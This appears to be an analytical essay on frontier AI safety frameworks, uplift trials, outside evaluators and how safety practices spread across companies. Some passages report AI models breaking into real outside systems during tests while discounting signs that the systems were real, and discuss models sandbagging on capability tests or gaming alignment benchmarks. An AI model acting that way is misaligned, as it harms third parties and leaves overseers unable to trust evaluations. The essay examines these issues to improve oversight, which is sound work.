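The laboratory trial produced some of the best evidence then available on the subject, but it was out of date when it appeared. According to METR (2026), which helped run the trial, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a launch. Four people spent more than a year setting up the trial, which then took eight weeks. Companies released four new frontier models during those weeks, and the results came out six months after the last session.

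The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure for one of the leading biology question sets. The shortage of people who know how to run such a study was a bigger obstacle than the cost. METR proposes running a trial about every six months, and more often over time, to check whether the quick tests are still informative. Companies would use the quick tests on each model in between. This schedule makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a launch. It wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for a danger so great that a few months of exposure would be intolerable.

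Despite its limits, the trial changed some people's minds. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with exceptional forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. The actual results were much lower, and METR says they led several people to reduce their estimates of the current risk. The rigorous test brought opinions closer to the evidence, as advocates of the frameworks had hoped, but it did so by making people less worried. Testing may therefore not always build support for stricter rules.

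By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite about the kind of danger that had been in doubt in May 2025. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. The uncertainty was now about CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

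The evidence for that threshold has familiar problems. MCNAIR's outside review of what Anthropic had published about Mythos 5.1 pointed out that the evidence depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such studies are slow and can be hard to interpret. *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on the earlier Mythos Preview model, reports a virology trial in which average scores rose from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with it. That is about two and a half times the control score, the same ratio as with Opus 4 a year before, although the task was different. A company could hardly use that ratio to explain to a government how much the danger had grown.

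### What the tests leave out

Even a perfect trial of one model would miss part of the risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treated Anthropic's first policy as an attempt to measure something nobody can observe directly, and identified six problems:

- It assessed models one at a time, though attackers can combine several.
- It counted only harm that a model causes directly.
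- It left the highest safety levels undefined.
- It didn't justify the numbers of deaths and dollars that made an event catastrophic.
- It relied on experts attacking the model, who can't try everything.
- It lacked a way to hold a developer responsible for rating a model too low.

Researchers can deal with some of this. Zhang and colleagues let people switch between models from several companies, as a real attacker might. It's much harder to see what test could measure the chance that AI sets off an arms race.

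Capability tests also assume that the model is trying. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, or behave better than it would with real users. Recent evidence suggests that a model's beliefs about its surroundings affect how it behaves. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. None of them hid an ability, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But if a model acts differently when it thinks nothing is real, its behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

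### Why cybersecurity gave clearer evidence

Cybersecurity tests avoid much of the ambiguity of biological tests. Testers can ask a model to break into a computer and see whether it succeeds, but they can't release a virus to find out whether a model's instructions work. Software maintainers can also check a reported flaw themselves, whatever they think of AI companies.

By June 2026, Anthropic's tests showed Mythos 5 far ahead of its public Opus 4.8 model at skills such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Real software soon provided more public evidence. In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Website operators could see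 this problem without agreeing about the long-term dangers of AI. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

The break-ins during tests were similarly persuasive because the victims were outside the company whose model broke in. Besides Anthropic's four cases and the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems, CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins of their own. Amodei has said that the Hugging Face break-in helped change his mind about slowing down, which is better evidence of its influence than the order of events alone.

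Still, entering one company's network doesn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe, and people could dispute how close it came. A more serious limit is that the tests are least clear for pandemics. The world can learn from a break-in because it can survive one, but the purpose of testing for pandemic risk is to convince people before an incident happens.

### Whom the evidence persuaded

In February 2026, Anthropic said that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It called government engagement a long-term project that wouldn't happen by itself as models crossed thresholds. Even evidence of actual risky use didn't bring quick action. In September, the company reported that scientists had used Claude for five risky biology projects. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had blocked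 them voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails against such use.

The US government did act on frontier models in the summer and autumn of 2026. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive. The White House Accord followed in September. Demonstrations and incidents may have prompted these actions where thresholds had failed to, but the dates alone don't show this. The export control may owe as much to rivalry with other countries as to any test result, and the Accord came after months of rapid AI progress and growing public concern, as well as soon after the break-ins. The dates are at least consistent with the idea that officials respond more readily to what a model has done than to what a company says it might be able to do.

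Anthropic concluded that using thresholds to create consensus "did not play out in practice", though it added that there had been some effect. Karnofsky thought the frameworks had achieved some success. They differ less on the facts than on what they count as success. Karnofsky points out that as models did better on tests, companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards. The frameworks also led Anthropic, at least, to publish more about risk, a practice that grew into its Risk Reports. By July 2025, every frontier company's framework mentioned biological risk, according to a review by Anthropic. That shows some agreement about which dangers deserve attention, although companies may have copied one another's lists.

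Anthropic was judging a more ambitious hope, that crossing a threshold would lead rival companies and governments to act together. Its pessimism seems right for the period up to February 2026, mainly because its tests never produced a finding on biological weapons that a sceptic would have had to accept. We therefore can't tell whether governments would have ignored such a finding.

The next laboratory trial may be easier to interpret, because experts no longer have to guess how well novices do without AI. METR suggests that if AI raised success by, say, 15 percentage points, people would now understand much better what that meant for policy. It also wants companies to decide before the results come in which ones would require safeguards, and to have those safeguards ready by then. Governments could do the same while nobody yet knows whose position the results will support.

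## Letting outsiders check and compare companies

A published framework gives outsiders a standard to judge a company by. Without one, a critic with no access to the company can usually offer only an opinion when it launches a model that looks dangerous. If the company has promised to test each new model for biological dangers and publish the results, anyone can check whether it has published them, even without knowing any biology.

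This reduces risk only if someone notices the shortfall and being exposed hurts the company. Suppose a company could save $10 million by skipping a round of tests and launching earlier, but would lose $50 million from departing customers if it were caught. If it cares only about money, it will skip the tests when it thinks the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If getting caught would cost it only $5 million through bad publicity, it will skip them even if it is certain to be caught.

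Transparency means that a company publishes information, verification means that someone else confirms it, and accountability means that a shortfall has consequences. For example, a company might report that its filter blocked 98% of 500 attempts to get weapons information. That is transparent, but nobody outside the company has seen the attempts, which may have been easy. An outside laboratory that adds harder attempts might find that the filter blocks only 80%. Even then, the company could keep selling the model without changing it. The company is accountable only if a board, a regulator or a large customer can make it fix the filter.

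### Grading policies and grading conduct

Several groups have tried to score companies' published promises. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company said in numbers how much risk it would accept, named the capabilities at which it would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of yet.

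The study came from SaferAI, whose founder had made similar criticisms of the first policy in 2023. In its July 2025 ratings of companies' risk management, SaferAI put Anthropic first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

A grade for a framework's text doesn't measure whether the company follows it. A company could raise its score by writing down a limit on acceptable risk that nobody uses, or it could lose marks for deleting a pause clause while keeping every safeguard.

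The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. In it, a panel of experts grades companies on their policies, their practices and their models' results on safety tests. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep increasingly powerful AI under human control.

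Part of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies in a questionnaire which outside organisations had tested a particular model before launch. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private groups, and said they had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The testers could contradict this answer if it were false. Outsiders would find it harder to check other answers, such as how managers would handle an emergency.

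In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

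| | What it grades | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of 12 frameworks | The frameworks | 8% to 35% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Policies and conduct of 8 companies | Public documents, safety tests and a questionnaire | C+ to D− |
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct of 16 companies | Public disclosures | Average just over 50% |

A zero in the last study means that outsiders found no public evidence of security, but the company may still have been secure. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. But without those details, the public cannot tell which companies are secure, and careful companies get no credit for what they spend on security.

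These scores are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how dangerous their models are, and nobody has shown that a better grade means a lower chance of catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI did best in the index, yet models from both broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The two companies may have looked harder for such incidents, or disclosed them more readily, than companies with lower grades.

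### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex

In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety documentation that usually came with a major launch. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for significant new public models. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, it had also promised to be open about how it assessed safety, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

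Google explained that the release was experimental, TechCrunch reported at the time. The company said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests. A longer document followed on 28 April. In August, TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reported that British politicians had signed an open letter about the delay. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

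The dispute depends on what counts as a release. Google's distinction would make sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but it is weak for a model the public could already use, because an attacker could misuse the model whether or not Google called it experimental.

No regulator could fine Google for breaking a voluntary promise, and the company kept the model on the market. But it published the first model card about two months before the model became generally available in June, earlier than its own explanation required. Criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but it did not delay the launch.

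In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against the model's own harmful behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had launched without them. Fortune reported that OpenAI read the requirement as applying only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

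Both sides may have sincerely believed their readings, but OpenAI benefited from the ambiguity because it had written the rule and decided what it meant at launch. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI publicly but couldn't make it delay the model. The stakes were higher than in Google's dispute because California's new law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, though only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

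### Risk Reports and the trigger for outside review

Developers often publish a system card when they launch a model. It describes what the model can do and how the company tested it, but it may not address whether the company as a whole is taking too much risk. Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 to address this, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. Each must cover all the company's public models, as well as any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misbehaviour or of automating research than the models in earlier reports. Internal models matter because a company can use a model to build the next one long before any customer sees it.

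Anthropic's Risk Reports must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. They must also disclose noteworthy changes to safeguards described in earlier reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make some danger unavoidable.

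Anthropic may cut text from the public version of its report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must disclose that each cut exists. At least 200 employees see the complete report and can object if the cuts mislead the public. This is a useful check if employees are willing to object.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version has been cut so heavily that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and the reasons for the cuts. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but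 not whether its judgements were right.

Anthropic said it set such a high threshold for outside review because there were no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, so it was treating them as an experiment. That fits Karnofsky's general warning about rigid promises, since a company that has hardly tried a procedure can't easily know whether to commit to following it every time.

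Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could at least have committed to working with suitable organisations, which would have given someone a reason to create them. Until then, they wrote, the company would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what the public could read.

Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum. It showed METR both the complete and public drafts of a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

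METR was more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's first regular Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research (METR 2026). METR then wrote a second review based on the changes Anthropic planned. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is some of the best evidence for outside scrutiny as a way to reduce risk, because an outsider found a weak argument that ordinary readers had less material to test, and the company agreed to revise it.

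The correction also only required Anthropic to improve an argument, which is much easier for a company than withdrawing a model. We therefore can't infer from the episode how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who thought a model was too dangerous to keep running.

Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, may therefore require a full review if the company makes extensive cuts to the report.

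### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that companies chose to show them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm a company's safety claims or add evidence to them. But testing a finished model can't reveal whether managers ignored a warning during its training.

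An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised in September to bring in such evaluators, and Anthropic first chose Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. Anthropic added METR in October. By then, several large developers had promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

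Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes terms that gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors had. Anthropic also said it was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

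| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | The company has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Cuts | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Comment on cuts | METR can say whether it finds them justified | Not specified in the announcement's main terms |

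A right to delay is less serious than a veto, but it can matter a lot if the finding concerns a model the company is about to launch. OpenAI's agreements were about three weeks old in early December, so it was too early to judge them by their results.

METR had already done a substantial assessment at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

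METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's internal version of a combined benchmark score, gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

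METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's threshold requires both that the pace double and that automation could plausibly explain the doubling. An outsider with only public benchmarks could have estimated the pace, but would have had much less evidence about the cause.

### What readers could not see

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators published their conclusions but disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

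For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. This may be because METR had already begun the work in August. If later assessments use the same terms, Anthropic's promise to remove only narrow categories of information will have little effect.

Companies withheld less in an earlier METR exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The two exercises covered different subjects, but the contrast suggests that evidence about how fast a company is progressing becomes more valuable to competitors just as it becomes more important to the public.

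Even so, METR's access revealed something about Anthropic's candour. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

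METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty in such an estimate is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The public wording therefore made a very close judgement look fairly clear. The wording wasn't false, and Anthropic had reasons to think the estimate was too high, but readers also needed to know how uncertain the conclusion was.

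AP (2026) reported the doubling on 5 November, the day METR published. Anthropic amended its prospectus five days later. METR's findings may have made it harder for the company to keep saying that it was below the threshold, but it may already have decided to declare that it had crossed it, so the dates don't show how much the outside pressure mattered.

### Assessors who need the company's permission

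An evaluator may be reluctant to upset a company it depends on. METR is less financially dependent on the companies it evaluates than many auditors are. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies. But METR says companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research.

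Accenture's independence is harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. A large consulting firm can survive losing one client, which gives it some independence, but the partner in charge of a billion-dollar programme has a strong reason to keep that client.

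In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that even METR fails the test. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. He also considers it too small, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

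The criticism about staffing is fair, because two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of work for one person. That is enough to study one question carefully, but not to watch every important decision at a company building frontier models. The charge that friendship makes METR too gentle fits its record less well. In May it criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and in November it published an uncomfortable comparison of the company's public statements and its private writing. However, neither finding required Anthropic to stop anything, and an evaluator might hesitate longer over one that did.

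The hardest problem to remove is that outside evaluators depend on the company for access. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, it planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The data had limitations, and OpenAI invited METR back twice to examine more and run further experiments. OpenAI's cooperation improved the investigation, but METR couldn't have insisted on the extra visits. Anthropic compares its own evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiner, whereas an AI company under a voluntary arrangement can end an evaluator's access, accept the bad publicity and choose someone else.

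More access also won't help much if nobody agrees on what to check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. If a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, its training may have taught it to game the benchmark, so an auditor could verify the score and still not know whether the model was safe.

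Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue over it and develop better standards. Anthropic objects that some of it would help attackers or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting past a filter, but a less convincing reason to withhold information about how quickly AI is speeding up research, because governments would need it to decide whether the whole industry should slow down. A trusted evaluator can tell governments its conclusions, but they can't examine its reasoning if most of the evidence stays inside the company.

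## Spreading safety practices from company to company

Even if a company makes its own models much safer, other companies' models can still put the world at risk. Amodei's answer is a race to the top, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and then uses "market-like forces" to get its rivals to adopt it. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

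In a race to the top, companies copy a rival's safety practice because copying benefits them, whatever other companies do. An agreement differs because each company accepts a cost on condition that the others accept it too. Suppose a safety report costs $2 million to produce and helps a company hire researchers who are worth $5 million to it. Every company then has a reason to publish one, even if no rival does. A six-month pause, however, might cost $3 billion in lost sales and earn $200 million in goodwill. No company that cares mainly about money would pause alone, although several might agree to pause together. A race to the top can therefore spread a practice only if the rewards for copying it exceed the cost.

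### How a practice spreads

Amodei's main example of such a reward is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

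This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody else can check the claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the message always reflects what recruits care about. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may mention X to show that they do. A rival would then overestimate how much X matters in hiring. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Still, a company that adopts X because of such an overestimate may drop it after noticing that recruits don't mind. Interest in X also may not lead to adoption, and a company that does adopt it may choose the least demanding version that it can mention in a job interview.

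Safety practices spread more easily when companies publish their techniques, because others can then copy them. A rival that reads how Anthropic built its classifiers can skip much of the research. A shared vocabulary also helps, because customers can ask two companies the same question and compare the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) proposes such a vocabulary for safeguards against biological misuse, based on discussions with experts inside and outside the industry.

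### From one framework to twelve

| Date | Spread of frameworks |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first |
| End of 2023 | OpenAI has adopted its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind has one too; 16 companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
| March 2025 | Twelve companies have published one, though xAI's is a draft |
| December 2025 | Still twelve |

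The Seoul promises are called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the signatories. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also required them to say at what point a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that point.

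Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after the deadline, lists twelve with frameworks. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing: Zhipu, 01.AI, Minimax, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

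Chinese developers are the largest gap. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The same document lists Z.ai as having published a framework, but this seems to be a mistake, because METR found none and neither did the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, which used evidence up to June 2026, also found none at DeepSeek, Alibaba or the French company Mistral. The lack of a framework doesn't prove that a company takes no precautions, and Chinese companies also have to follow Chinese regulations. But all four companies release the weights of some of their models, and anyone who downloads those can remove the safeguards.

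### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France brought companies and governments together to make another set of commitments, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Only five of the ten companies had signed at Seoul. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

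The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments in some ways. The signatories agreed to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. But it is weaker on holding models back. Companies promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk tolerable. The developers who signed in Paris promised to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training, but didn't say how dangerous it would have to be before they used them. They agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

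Such a promise may reveal little. Mistral signed, but it had made a more specific promise in 2024, missed the deadline, and still had no framework more than a year later.

### What companies copied

A company can copy the document, the tests, the safeguards or the willingness to wait. METR counted which elements appeared in the twelve frameworks in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
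|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Security for the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Serious effort to draw out a model's abilities in tests | 7 |

Some of these passages are much weaker than others. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but didn't say what would make a pause necessary. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has no capability thresholds.

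xAI did set numerical limits, which many critics had asked for. One of them requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about release, so a model could fail without anything happening.

Companies have copied cheap tests more readily than expensive ones. For example, none of the nine companies in the 2026 index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute examined. Willingness to pause has spread least, and the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Companies have copied the framework document widely but its expensive commitments much less, as one would expect if they copy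 what is profitable.

### Filters for biological weapons

The best evidence that a real safeguard can spread comes from the summer of 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how four companies changed their position within about three months. Until then, each had said its models lacked dangerous biological abilities. In May, Anthropic said it could no longer rule them out for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI said the same about ChatGPT Agent in July, and in August so did Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI about Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier. All four said they had put safeguards in place.

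The quality of the companies' safeguards and disclosures varied a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI explained their classifiers and published decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind used classifiers too but disclosed almost nothing about them. xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were, and its model still answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. According to the article, xAI may have chosen narrow filters on purpose. But when two companies use the same word, such as "filter", their protections can look more alike than they are.

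The timing alone doesn't show that the others copied Anthropic, because their models were reaching similar levels in biology at about the same time and each company's own tests could have led it to act. Anthropic's announcement may still have influenced them, since it is harder for a company to call its model harmless after a rival has admitted that a model with similar scores might not be. Anthropic had also published its safeguard method three months earlier, and it later published a design that is much cheaper to run. That design could make the safeguard easier for rivals to copy, which may do more to spread it than Anthropic's example.

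Protection of the weights lagged behind. According to the article, models with these abilities needed the third of RAND's five security levels. Google DeepMind claimed only the second, and the article's guess was that OpenAI was slightly above that. xAI claimed that its security was sufficient but offered no evidence. Companies get little public credit for good security, so they have less to gain by copying it.

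When only some companies adopt them, safety practices are much more useful against accidents than against determined attackers. A terrorist turned away by one company's filter can still go to any capable company without one, so most of the benefit of filters comes only when the last such company adds one. Practices that prevent a model from causing harm by itself reduce risk with each company that adopts them. If each of five companies has a 2% chance of a disastrous accident in a year, and a better training practice halves it, each company that adopts the practice takes about one percentage point off a total risk of about 10%.

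### Would rivals have acted anyway?

OpenAI published a framework within a few months of Anthropic's, but most of the other companies waited until they had promised governments at Seoul that they would publish one, although Amodei said at an event recorded in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that they all followed within a few months. The spread then stopped. In March 2026, Williams and Freund still counted eleven adopters besides Anthropic, the same as a year before. The Future of Life Institute points out that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. These companies may have been preparing for the law more than copying a rival.

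Even OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't clearly show imitation, because METR had also been promoting the idea. Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks looked like more than whether companies wrote anything about catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund say many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. That influence could matter a good deal, because a government seeking promises from an industry can ask for more once one company has shown what a detailed promise looks like.

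The six companies that published nothing after Seoul are a rough comparison group. They had made the same promise, faced the same deadline, and could have copied the same documents as the companies that published. So a government's request and an example to copy weren't enough to make them publish. The companies that did publish presumably had some further reason, such as staff who wanted a framework or customers who asked about safety.

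It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators. OpenAI followed about two months after Anthropic, but Amodei mentions that the White House Accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry in the meantime. Anthropic's example and the government's request may each have made the other more effective, and their effects can't be separated from the timing alone.

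### Leading from the front or from second place

A company can set an example at the frontier only by building frontier models, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei acknowledges that a race to the top works better for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others' practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

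Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. This might be a fair trade if the best safety practices were good enough, but he thinks they are still "woefully inadequate" and won't make up for the faster progress.

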